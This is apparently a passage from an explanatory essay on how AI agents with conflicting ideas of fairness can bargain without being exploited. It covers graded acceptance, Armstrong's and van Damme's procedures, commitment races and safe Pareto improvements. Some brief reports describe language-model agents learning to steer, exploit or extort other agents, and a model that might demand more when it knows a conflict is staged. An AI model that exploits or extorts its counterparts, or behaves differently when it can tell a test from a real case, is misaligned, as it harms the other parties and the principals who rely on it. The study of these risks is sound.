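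Other researchers have tried to do without a fixed list of norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that join an existing group and infer its norms from how members behave. The agents assume that most members follow one shared set of norms. This assumption suits a newcomer to an established market, but it is less useful when two agents arrive from different markets, because they may have no norm in common.

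### Agents that test their partners

An agent can also find out what a partner will accept by trying something and watching the response. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that most research on agents that meet unfamiliar partners assumes that everyone has the same goal. Agents with the same goal have no conflict over the split, but the methods from this research may still be useful for detecting norms.

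*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) presents the method closest to norm switching. Agents trained only with partners that never change convention learn to follow the partner, even if the partner could have switched to something better for both. Sriraman and colleagues therefore added training partners that can follow some conventions but not others. Their agent learned to try a more valuable convention first and to give way if the partner didn't respond. When some conventions were worth more than others, then with adaptable partners the agent did 10% to 50% better than earlier methods, and with fixed partners it did up to 5% worse. In a 20-round matrix game, it tested a fixed partner for three to six rounds before giving way, while most of the other agents took one to three.

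The same approach could help in a bargaining game. Suppose the first player in the B and S game faces a partner playing S, and plays B for three rounds before yielding. If the partner never switches, the first player earns 34 over 20 rounds, compared with 40 if it had yielded at once. If the partner switches to B in the fourth round, the first player earns 68. Testing the partner is therefore worthwhile if more than about 18% of such partners would switch. But a partner that made the same calculation would also hold out for three rounds, and then both would yield in the same round and mismatch again. In an April 2026 draft, Sriraman and colleagues suggested extending their method to agents with partly conflicting interests, but they tested it only with shared rewards.

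When interests do conflict, adaptable agents tend to lose out to stubborn ones. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulates a game much like B and S, in which one type of player kept choosing its preferred option even when that earned it nothing. Every learning agent gave way to this type, but two players of this type earned nothing against each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned to steer and exploit other learning agents in several games, including chicken (the hawk-dove game). The steering agents reduced their own cooperation faster when the opponent was more cooperative at the start.

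There is some evidence that agents trying to exploit each other can both become more cooperative. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a wide range of simple strategies. The agents learned to work out a partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these agents learned to extort it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

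This result may not extend to bargaining agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, so two agents that each push the other to cooperate are pushing towards the same outcome. In the B and S game, the first player would push towards B and the second towards S. Weis and colleagues didn't test a game of this kind, and their result gives no reason to expect the players to settle on either outcome.

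## Accepting an unfair split only when the other side also loses

In the game with B and S, a first player that switches norms rewards the second for insisting on S, because the second then gets 2 instead of 1. The first player can remove this incentive without ruling out S by accepting S slightly less than half the time and otherwise letting the round fail. A second player that insists on S then averages just under 1, so it gains nothing by insisting. The first player also averages just under 1 against this opponent, while a tolerant agent would get 2 and a strict one 0.

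Under *graded acceptance*, an agent accepts an unfair split only with a probability low enough, or at a size small enough, that the other side does worse on average than it would with a fair split.

### A compromise below both fair splits

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can make binding deals because each can read the other's program. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without a deal, both defect every round and get 8 each. The first agent considers it fair for both to cooperate every round and get 12 each.

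Suppose the partner will cooperate in only three of the four rounds, which would give the first agent 9 and the partner 14. The first agent would get 1 more by agreeing than by refusing, but partners that know it accepts such terms will never offer it better ones. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it should refuse.

The harder case is a partner that sincerely believes the fair payoffs are 11 and 13. (The numbers are only illustrative. In this game, the partner can't average more than 12.7 if the first agent gets 11.) Yudkowsky's solution is to settle on something worse for both:

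| Outcome | First agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 8 | 8 |
| Fair according to the first agent | 12 | 12 |
| Fair according to the partner | 11 | 13 |
| Acceptable compromise | 10 | 11 |

The partner gets 11 from the compromise, but it would have got 12 by accepting the first agent's idea of fairness. Claiming that it deserved 13 leaves it 1 worse off, so it has no reason to make that claim unless it believes the claim is true. The partner can reason in the same way about the first agent, which gets 10 and could have had 11. Both still do better than they would with no deal.

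To find such a compromise, each agent makes a list that starts with the outcome it considers fair and continues with outcomes that are progressively worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The agents then look for an outcome that is on both lists. At each step down the list, the agent may lose more than its partner, as long as the partner also loses something. Yudkowsky suggests ending the list well above the no-deal payoffs, so that a partner with a very skewed idea of fairness gets no deal.

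The two manufacturers' purchasing agents could use this rule. Suppose each will take less than its fair share only if the other company also falls short of the share the agent thinks it deserves, by at least 10 cents for every dollar the agent gives up. In thousands of dollars, with *x* for the larger company and *y* for the smaller, the larger company's agent requires

*y* ≤ 20 − 0.1(80 − *x*),

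and the smaller company's agent requires

*x* ≤ 50 − 0.1(50 − *y*).

The best outcome that meets both conditions gives the larger company about 46.7 and the smaller one 16.7. The companies could reach it by ordering fewer units together. They would lose more than a third of the possible saving, but strict agents would lose all of it. If the larger company's agent had exaggerated by claiming that 90–10 was fair, the companies would have got 45.6 and 5.6, leaving the larger company 1.1 worse off.

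### Accepting an offer some of the time

A responder in the ultimatum game can't shrink the deal, but it can lower the proposer's expected payoff by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose the pot is 100, the responder thinks 50 each is fair, and the proposer wants to keep 60. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer averages 60*p*, which is less than the 50 from a fair split if *p* is below 5/6. At just under 5/6, the proposer expects just under 50 and the responder about 33. A strict responder would reject this offer and get 0. A fully tolerant one would accept it and get 40, but would also give proposers a reason to make such offers.

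More generally, let *F* be the proposer's fair payoff, *k* the amount it is trying to keep and *d* what it gets after a refusal. The responder should accept an unfair offer with probability

*p* < (*F* − *d*) / (*k* − *d*).

One reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post came close to this rule. It suggested accepting the (11, 13) split 80% of the time, which gives the partner, on average, the same 12 it would get from the fair split. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, points out that this leaves the partner indifferent between the two splits, so the probability has to be slightly lower.

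Yudkowsky's 2016 page on the ultimatum game gives a formula for how much lower. For an offer of *q* out of 100, the responder accepts with probability

(50 / (100 − *q*))^1.01.

The exponent makes the proposer's average fall slightly each time the offer is lowered. The last two columns use human players' acceptance rates from the same page.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | People who accept | Proposer's average with people |
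|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 96% | 48 |
| 40 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 79% | 47.4 |
| 30 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 45% | 31.5 |
| 20 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 27% | 21.6 |
| 10 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 20% | 18 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the formula does. When the offer is below 40, the proposer ends up with, on average, roughly what it offered. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be sensible when some other responders are more tolerant. Suppose most responders have a 70% chance of accepting an offer of 30, which gives the proposer an average of 49, but a few have a 90% chance, which gives an average of 63. If more than 1 in 14 responders are tolerant, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering 30 than 50. To prevent this, the others have to refuse more often. If one responder in five is tolerant, the rest can accept 30 only about two-thirds of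 the time.

Some people are too lenient by this standard. Among players who scored high on a test of reflective thinking, 92% accepted an offer of 40, so proposers who made that offer would average 55.

Yudkowsky also cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which players were far more willing to accept 20% of the pot if they knew the proposer couldn't offer more. A responder who only dislikes unequal outcomes would refuse just as often whether or not the proposer had a choice. If the responder refuses in order to influence offers, there is no reason to refuse when the proposer had no choice. But players may have refused because they resented the proposer's intentions, so this result doesn't show that people follow anything like the formula.

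An agent needs to refuse less often if a failed deal is very bad for the other side. Samin gives the example of a game of chicken in which a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other driver swerves and -100 if they crash, while the fair payoff is 2. By the formula above, the other driver can swerve with a probability of up to 102/105, or about 97%, without letting the reckless driver do better than by cooperating. But the remaining 3% of cases end in a crash, so this policy can do serious harm if it fails to deter the threat.

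### When the proposer can try again

The responder's lottery stops working if the proposer can run it more than once. Suppose the responder accepts an offer of 40 with probability 5/6, and the proposer can repeat a refused offer without penalty. With two tries, the chance of acceptance is 35/36, so the proposer expects about 58. With unlimited tries, the proposer is certain to get 60, the same as if the responder were fully tolerant.

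Commenters on Samin's post found that a proposer can still get more than a fair share even if the responder refuses every further unfair offer after the first refusal. The proposer opens by offering 10, which the responder accepts with a probability of just under 5/9. If the responder refuses, the proposer offers the fair 50. On average, the proposer gets about 72 and the responder about 28.

In both cases the responder has used the wrong value for *d*, because a refused proposer doesn't get 0 if it can make another offer. If the proposer can fall back on the fair split, *d* is 50 and, by the formula, the responder should never accept the unfair opening offer. If a refusal delays the fair split by one round and the discount factor is 0.9, *d* is 45 and the responder can accept an offer of 10 up to one time in nine.

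The commenters advise rejecting or countering every offer until the other side won't improve its terms, and running the lottery only on the final offer. This requires knowing which offer is final. A partner may also return with a better offer for an innocent reason, such as learning that its alternative is worse than it expected. An agent that ignores all later offers will lose some of these deals, but one that considers them may be dealing with a partner that deliberately made a worse first offer, knowing it could improve the offer if refused. The commenters found no strategy that avoids both problems.

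The larger company's outside options likewise affect how often the smaller manufacturer's agent can accept an unfair offer. If the agent thinks 50–50 is fair and is offered 20 out of 100, it can accept up to 5/8 of the time. If the larger company could save 30 with another partner after a refusal, the limit falls to 2/5. Yudkowsky warns in a 2013 post that offering to trade less when the terms are worse does not deter a partner that can get the rest elsewhere.

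To use this approach, an agent has to know roughly what a deal is worth to its partner. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs not to give in at all, and one that knows a little to give in with a probability low enough to be safe. Suppose an offer would earn the responder 40 and the proposer either 60 or 100. An equal split would give the proposer 50 in the first case and 70 in the second, so the limits on the responder's probability of accepting are 83% and 70%. A cautious responder has to use 70%, and if the proposer's gain is 60, it loses more deals than necessary.

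### What the other side thinks each side deserves

Yudkowsky accepted some waste because of an earlier proof by Stuart Armstrong. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that, given a few other assumptions, any rule that always picks an efficient deal will sometimes reward a player for lying about its preferences. Lying can be extremely effective against the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. A player that knows everyone's preferences picks the deal it wants and claims that it would prefer no deal to any of the others. Only that deal is then available, and the other side may get barely more than its disagreement payoff. If both players lie like this, they usually end up with no deal. A player can use a false claim about what is fair for the same purpose.

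In a reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Armstrong suggested a way to waste less. Each player states what it considers a fair split, and if the claims conflict, each gets what the other player's split would give it. In Yudkowsky's example, the first agent gets 11 and its partner gets 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. The manufacturers get 50 and 20, compared with 46.7 and 16.7 under the 10-cent penalty. Neither player can gain by claiming a larger share, because its claim affects only what the other player gets.

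But that also means an agent can harm its partner without losing anything. If the larger manufacturer's agent claims that 90–10 is fair, its company still gets 50, while the smaller company's payoff drops from 20 to 10. One commenter imagined agents called "pirates", which choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is the same either way. An agent that isn't a pirate could still threaten to lower its estimate of what its partner deserves unless the partner makes concessions. Yudkowsky's rule would give a pirate a reason not to harm its partner, even if the penalty were tiny.

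As the penalty shrinks, Yudkowsky's outcome approaches Armstrong's. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in how much agents should give up to protect against spite and mistakes. Agents that trust each other could set the penalty close to zero.

Reducing the size of a deal also wastes less than refusing it at random. If the smaller manufacturer's agent can only accept or refuse the 80–20 split, it accepts up to 5/8 of the time, and at that rate the companies average 50 and 12.5. Random refusal destroys part of both companies' shares. Under Armstrong's rule the larger company still gets 50, but the smaller one gets 20, because the rule destroys only the 30 they disagree about. An agent that can negotiate the size of a deal should therefore do that first and refuse at random only when it faces a final offer.

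Another commenter proposed giving the disputed amount to a third agent so that it isn't wasted. The manufacturers could give the 30 to another company, for example. But that company would profit from their disagreement and could secretly bribe one of them to keep it going.

### The formal version

*Nonexploited bargaining* formalizes Yudkowsky's idea for games with any number of players. Each player has a *fair set* of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. An outcome specifies how every player acts, including the probability of each action. The procedure considers only the outcomes that are in every player's fair set. It picks one of these such that switching to any other would not make one player better off without making another worse off.

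This works only if the fair sets have something in common. To guarantee that, each fair set must come from a response rule. For any outcome *r*, player *i*'s rule *f*ᵢ(*r*) lists the ways of acting that would leave player *i* unexploited. The outcome is in the player's fair set if the player's own part of it, *r*ᵢ, is on that list:

*F*ᵢ = {*r* : *r*ᵢ ∈ *f*ᵢ(*r*)}.

The list of acceptable responses can never be empty, whatever the other players do. If the list contains two ways of acting, it must also contain every mixture of them. The rule must also have a closed graph, which roughly means that if a response stays acceptable as the others' behaviour approaches some point, it must still be acceptable at that point.

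Together, the players' rules map each outcome to a set of outcomes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a map with these properties has a fixed point, an outcome that belongs to the set the map assigns to it. At such a point, every player acts as its own rule allows, so the outcome is in all the fair sets. The shared outcomes also form a closed and bounded set, so at least one of them can't be improved for everyone.

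For example, take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, their payoffs are

*U*₁ = 2*q* − *p* and *U*₂ = 2*p* − *q*.

Both get 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they never do. But suppose each thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each then claims 1.1 for itself and would allow the other 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1 only if the other's payoff falls below 0.8 by at least a tenth of the difference. For the first player, the condition is

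0.8 − *U*₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − *U*₁),

which works out as *p* ≤ (40*q* + 23)/70. The limit on *p* changes smoothly with *q* and stays between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies. The second player has the same condition with *p* and *q* swapped. The best outcome that satisfies both is *p* = *q* = 23/30, where each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give each of them 0.8.

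The condition limits what a partner can gain but doesn't protect the player from losses. If the second player never cooperates, the first may still cooperate up to 33% of the time, and at that rate the first player gets −0.33 and the second gets 0.66. Yudkowsky's original definition rules this out, because it allows an agent to do worse than the no-deal outcome only if its partner does too. Requiring *p* to be no more than 2*q* would keep the first player from losing, and the theorem would still apply.

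The theorem guarantees that a shared outcome exists, but not that it is good or unique. If one player accepts any outcome in which it always cooperates, and the other objects only to getting less than its partner, the second can cooperate with any probability. None of these outcomes is better for both players than another, and the procedure doesn't determine which to choose.

### Where the fair point comes from

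None of these rules determines what is fair. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" solution to that problem, and graded acceptance can enforce almost any view of fairness. A responder that thinks it deserves 90 can accept an offer of 50 just under one time in five. The proposer then averages less than the 10 it would keep by offering 90, so a selfish proposer that knows this will offer 90.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about using the rule in everyday life, asks why a responder that can announce its policy would ask for only half. The commenter suggests accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. That policy works badly because the proposer does best to offer two-thirds, which the responder accepts only 44% of the time, for an average of about 30% of the total. But a responder that always accepted two-thirds, and accepted lower offers just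 rarely enough that the proposer gained nothing by making them, would do better than one that asked for half.

Yudkowsky replies that the proposer can use the same rule. If a responder insists on 90, a proposer that considers 50 fair can offer 90 just under 5/9 of the time and otherwise make an offer that the responder will refuse. The responder then averages less than the 50 it would have received by accepting half. So an agent can't gain by claiming more than others think it deserves.

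This argument would work equally well for another norm. If everyone thought that responders deserved 90, no proposer could gain by offering less. As in the Nash demand game, many splits can be stable once people expect them. Graded acceptance can protect a norm that agents already share, but it can't create one. People also tend to think that whatever favours their own side is fair, so a builder may start an agent with a biased norm in good faith.

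### The cost of honest disagreement

The rule can leave agents worse off even if nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose A proposes the Nash split of the server, (50, 25), to a B that considers the egalitarian split fair. B should accept just under two-thirds of the time, so that A averages slightly less than the 33.3 it would get from the egalitarian split. B then averages about 16.7, less than the 25 it would get by being tolerant. About a third of these deals fail, even though both agents have impartial norms. If both could agree to shrink the deal, Armstrong's rule would give them 33.3 and 25 with no risk of failure.

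Without adjustment, A and B keep losing a third of their deals. Agents that met often could avoid this loss by revising their norms towards each other, but that would again reward a partner that keeps insisting. When a commenter asked about this, Samin answered that children learning to share might adjust their idea of fairness after many refusals, whereas adults dealing with very different beings probably shouldn't. The same commenter warned that in complicated negotiations, where ideas of fairness can be very far apart, the rule might be almost as bad as never giving in.

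These losses bring a benefit only if partners know about the policy in advance. Even then, as another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* pointed out, a well-informed, selfish proposer would offer 50 under either graded acceptance or a fixed minimum of half. Graded acceptance does better than a fixed minimum when the proposer makes a mistake, can't see the policy, or has a different idea of fairness. These cases are likely to be common when agents come from different builders.

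### Making the refusals credible

Graded acceptance protects the responder only if partners believe that it will refuse whenever the lottery selects refusal. Occasional refusals are harder to verify than a fixed minimum. A responder that refuses one unfair offer in six will accept ten in a row about 16% of the time, so a partner might need to see many deals to distinguish it from a fully tolerant responder.

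*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried the method on an employer before an annual performance review. The published terms were a 100% chance of staying for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% for a formal improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the author stayed. The boss didn't see the roll. The author had offered to commit in advance to a hidden number that would generate the result, so the boss could check it afterwards, but the company didn't think this was necessary. Software agents could use such a check routinely. The author worked on a financial risk team, and a commenter warned that colleagues in a workplace less comfortable with probabilities might see the method as a nasty trick.

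A partner can also try to present its own demand as a limit it doesn't control. Companies do this when they send customer-service staff who aren't authorized to offer refunds, and a manufacturer could do it with a purchasing agent that can't accept less than 80. Samin proposes treating such an agent as if its principal had made the demand, because the principal restricted it in order to influence the other side. But a real natural limit is no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky notes that nobody should turn down the grain from a field because the field yields an "unfair" amount.

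### Whether a rational agent would refuse

Under *causal decision theory*, the standard view, an agent should judge an action by its effects, so a responder that has already received an offer of 40 should accept it. Yudkowsky and Samin rely on *logical decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its algorithm does everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. If the proposer predicts the responder's policy before making an offer, a policy of sometimes refusing 40 may be why the proposer offers 50.

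Nobody has derived graded acceptance from such a theory. Yudkowsky's 2016 page says so and presents the rule as an informal suggestion. In 2024, commenters on Samin's post still described the derivation as an open problem.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that an agent's choice of decision theory matters less than whether others will respond to its commitments. An agent that follows causal decision theory can commit to a policy beforehand if it expects others to see the commitment and respond. According to DiGiovanni, committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the bargaining problem only if almost all capable agents do the same, or if partners choose the best reply to the policy. He doubts that either condition holds. An agent that uses the rule deliberately avoids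 adapting to its partner's demands, and a partner can refuse to adapt for the same reason.

The result could be what Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls a commitment race, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others do, sometimes with disastrous results. In an example from an April 2026 research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done.

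Samin thinks that a proposer gains nothing by committing early against graded acceptance. If the proposer has locked in an offer of 40, the responder still accepts with a probability of just under 5/6, so the proposer would have done better to offer 50. This is correct, but the proposer may have committed because it expected tolerant responders, and it can't change its offer once it learns otherwise.

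How much this matters depends on how many proposers are like that. Suppose a share *z* of them offer 40 whatever the responder does, and the rest make the offer that pays them best. A responder using graded acceptance averages 33.3 with the first kind and 50 with the second. A tolerant responder gets at most 40 from either, if 40 is the least it accepts. Graded acceptance is better if

33.3*z* + 50(1 − *z*) > 40,

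which is true as long as *z* is below 60%. It also beats full strictness at any *z* above zero, because a strict responder gets nothing from the fixed offers. DiGiovanni's objection therefore shows that the rule can fail, but in ordinary trade most partners would have to be unresponsive before tolerance became the better policy. If a failed deal also cost the responder 100, the threshold would fall to 30%. DiGiovanni is mainly worried about conflicts between very powerful AI systems, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

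He also raises a problem with Yudkowsky's descending lists. An aggressive agent that expects a friendly one to back down would decline to use them, because the friendly agent might demand more once it knew the worst outcome was ruled out. The friendly agent could promise not to raise its demands, but its partner would have to verify what the friendly agent would have demanded without the lists.

A reply to Samin argues that the two sides of a threat are in symmetric positions. The target wants to ignore threats so that others won't make them, and the threatener wants to ignore refusals so that targets will give in. Refusing an unfair offer is also hard to distinguish from making a threat. In the discussion of his post, Samin agrees that a lender who repossesses a house isn't making a threat, because repossession is in the lender's interest anyway. A responder that refuses 40 doesn't meet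 that standard, because it gives up 40 in order to change what proposers do. Its defence is that it only takes away the proposer's gain from being unfair, which again depends on knowing what is fair.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find some way out, but Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, is sceptical. Greater intelligence helps you beat a human at Go but not a copy of yourself, and Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, because smarter agents get better at coordinating but also at tricking each other for a larger share. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent never needs to avoid learning about others. Soto agreed, but said that agents must still decide in advance how far their actions should depend on what they learn, and that agents with different initial beliefs will decide this differently. He said he had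 never seen a convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on the same notion of fairness, and asked for one.

DiGiovanni concedes that extreme demands are riskier than fair ones, because fewer agents accept them, and he expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But he objects to treating this as guaranteed. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes the same position in its 2026 agenda, so it works on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that benefit every side without requiring them to agree on what is fair.

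## Agreeing on a procedure when the parties cannot agree on a split

Agents that disagree about a fair split may still agree on how to handle the disagreement. Economists have designed procedures that turn two conflicting bargaining solutions into a single outcome. A more modest option is a safe Pareto improvement. In the simplest kind, the agents keep their conflicting demands and only reduce the harm from failing to agree.

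### Bargaining over the bargaining solution

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, Van Damme (1986) proposed a procedure in which each side names a bargaining solution instead of a payoff. If the resulting demands conflict, the procedure removes every deal that would give either side more than it demanded. It then applies both solutions to the remaining deals, and repeats these steps as long as the demands conflict.

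Suppose A and B share the server, and A names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives it 55.6, while B names the Nash solution, which gives it 25. Meeting both demands would take 105.6 hours. The first removal lowers A's best possible payoff from 100 to 55.6 and B's from 40 to 25. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the removed deals, so B still demands 25. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of their best payoffs, and A's best payoff has fallen by a larger percentage than B's, so A's demand drops to 52.6. It drops to 51.3 in the next round and approaches 50, A's payoff under the Nash solution.

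If both sides named Kalai-Smorodinsky, B would get only 22.2, so B does better by naming Nash. A then gets 50 whichever of the two it names, so both sides naming Nash is an equilibrium. Van Damme proved that no other solution has this property in every bargaining problem, provided that the sides may name only solutions that are efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and *risk sensitive*. A solution is risk sensitive if neither side loses when the other becomes more risk-averse.

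The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose A names the Nash solution and demands 50, while B names the egalitarian solution and demands 33.3. The procedure removes every deal that gives either side more than it demanded, but (50, 25) and (33.3, 33.3) both remain available. Both solutions satisfy the independence axiom, so each still selects the same deal. The demands stay the same in every round, and the agents never reach a deal.

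Among the four main solutions, only Kalai-Smorodinsky changes when the procedure removes deals, so the procedure resolves only three of the six possible conflicts. In all three, the side that named Kalai-Smorodinsky ends up with the other side's solution, however bad it is. If A names the utilitarian solution and B names Kalai-Smorodinsky, B's demand falls from 22.2 to 15.4 to 11.8 and continues toward zero. Under this procedure, a side is in effect tolerant if it names Kalai-Smorodinsky and strict if it names any of the others.

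This helps explain van Damme's result. Of the solutions he allows, only Nash's satisfies the independence axiom, so an agent that names it never has to change its proposal. That gives the agent an advantage in the procedure, but it isn't evidence that the Nash solution is fairer. An agent that thinks payoffs are comparable also has no reason to accept a restriction that rules out its own norm.

### Building up from what both solutions allow

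*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes a procedure that raises the disagreement point in each round until it approaches the Pareto frontier. One way to do this, which Rachmilevitch suggests, is to guarantee each side the lower of the two payoffs that the named solutions would give it, and then apply both solutions to what is left.

This version settles the conflict between Nash and egalitarian agents. The first round guarantees A a payoff of 33.3 and B a payoff of 25, which leaves 16.7 hours. Applying the same two rules to those hours raises the guarantees to 38.9 and 29.2 and leaves 2.8 hours. With further rounds, the payoffs approach 40 for A and 30 for B, as A's share approaches 40 hours and B's approaches 60.

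But a side can gain by naming a more extreme solution. If A names the utilitarian solution instead of Nash's, B's guarantee is zero in every round, because the utilitarian solution never gives B anything. A's guarantee rises from 33.3 to 55.6 and eventually approaches 100. B would be foolish to agree to this procedure without a limit on what A may name, and they might disagree about the limit.

### Making failure less costly

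A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in the agents' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without it, whatever the agents would have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. If only one country demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets −5.

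The countries can instead tell their commissions to make their demands without sending an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if each country still lost 5. The commissions then weigh the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, since otherwise one of them could invade unopposed.

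In the server example, suppose the principals of A and B arrange that if their agents fail to agree, each side still gets 20 hours, worth 20 to A and 10 to B. They tell the agents to bargain as if failure still left both with nothing. If A insists on 50 and B insists on 33.3, the agents fail as before, but their principals get 20 and 10 instead of nothing. If the agents would have reached a deal, they reach the same deal. Neither principal has to predict whether the agents will agree, or agree with the other principal about what is fair.

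Telling the agents to ignore the new fallback is essential. In the earlier single-population model, about 18% of agents end up strict. If agents took the fallback into account, holding out would be less risky, so that share would rise to 31% and the proportion of meetings that fail would rise from 3% to 9%. Each failure would do less damage, but average payoffs would still fall from 34.3 to 33.5. If the agents kept their old demands, the average would instead rise to 34.8.

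Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument assumes that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses a similar assumption to study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. The assumption is doubtful for language models, whose acceptance rates in an ultimatum game changed when researchers changed only the language. A model that can tell a staged conflict from a real one might also make bolder demands in the staged one, whatever its instructions.

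Safe improvements can also make successful deals better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this, because swerving is always better for it. But the players can agree to use that option unless both choose to dare, and to share the 8 through a payment. If both choose to dare, a lottery decides whether they really do or both swerve instead, which averages −2 each. The payoffs change as follows:

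| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. No result is worse for either player, and most are better. The players might be unable to agree on a single outcome instead, because each may expect to dare while the other swerves. Each would then expect 5, and no available outcome gives both players that much. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable.

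*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to anyone who must choose between sets of rules without knowing how people will play under them. The operator of a marketplace for agents could use it to compare rules for handling failed negotiations.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

A safe improvement works only if both sides adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked when each side would choose to do so. In their model, each principal submits a computer program that can read the other side's program before acting.

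AI agents that can read each other's code may still fail to reach a deal. In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants pick different slots, nobody gets anything. A principal that expects the other's program to yield to a firm demand does best to submit a program that always picks the principal's own favourite slot. If both principals expect this, their programs pick different slots and the meeting doesn't happen.

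DiGiovanni and colleagues add a *renegotiation* step to the programs:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both sides used their original programs.
2. If the result is inefficient, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
3. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they do what the original programs would have done.

In the scheduling example, both programs could propose slot 3. A principal that adds this step gains if the proposals match and loses nothing if they don't, as long as the other side doesn't punish programs for being willing to renegotiate.

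The two sides might still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides. Conditional offers matter because a program that offered slot 3 to everyone might get it even when its partner would have accepted something better.

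The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, a principal never expects to do worse by adding a particular group of fallback outcomes to its set. If both principals add them, each is guaranteed at least the payoff from its worst efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each principal.

In the game with B and S, the efficient outcomes range from (4, 1) to (2, 2), so the guarantee is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. The players would get these payoffs if they both chose B a third of the time, both chose S a third of the time, and got nothing the remaining third. Stastny and colleagues proved that these payoffs are also the limit for agents that each stick to their own norm in this game.

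Like graded acceptance, the fallback can't be more generous, because insisting on S would then earn the second player more than accepting B. Macé and colleagues (2024) note the connection to Yudkowsky's proposal in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. They prove, under their assumptions, that each agent would choose to take part, and point out that Yudkowsky didn't prove this.

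How much the guarantee is worth depends on how bad failure is. The efficient deals for the server range from (100, 0) to (20, 40), so A is guaranteed only 20 and B is guaranteed 0, which is no more than B would get if the negotiation failed. The two manufacturers can divide the saving in any way, so each is guaranteed zero and the guarantee adds nothing. But if losing the server would stop a project and leave A with a payoff of −50, the guarantee would raise A's worst payoff from −50 to 20. Macé and colleagues have cases like this in mind, such as a nuclear standoff in which both sides would rather give in to any demand than be annihilated.

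A stronger guarantee isn't possible under the same assumptions. If a player is confident enough that its partner will eventually accept the player's favourite outcome, it has no reason to offer its partner anything better than the minimum.

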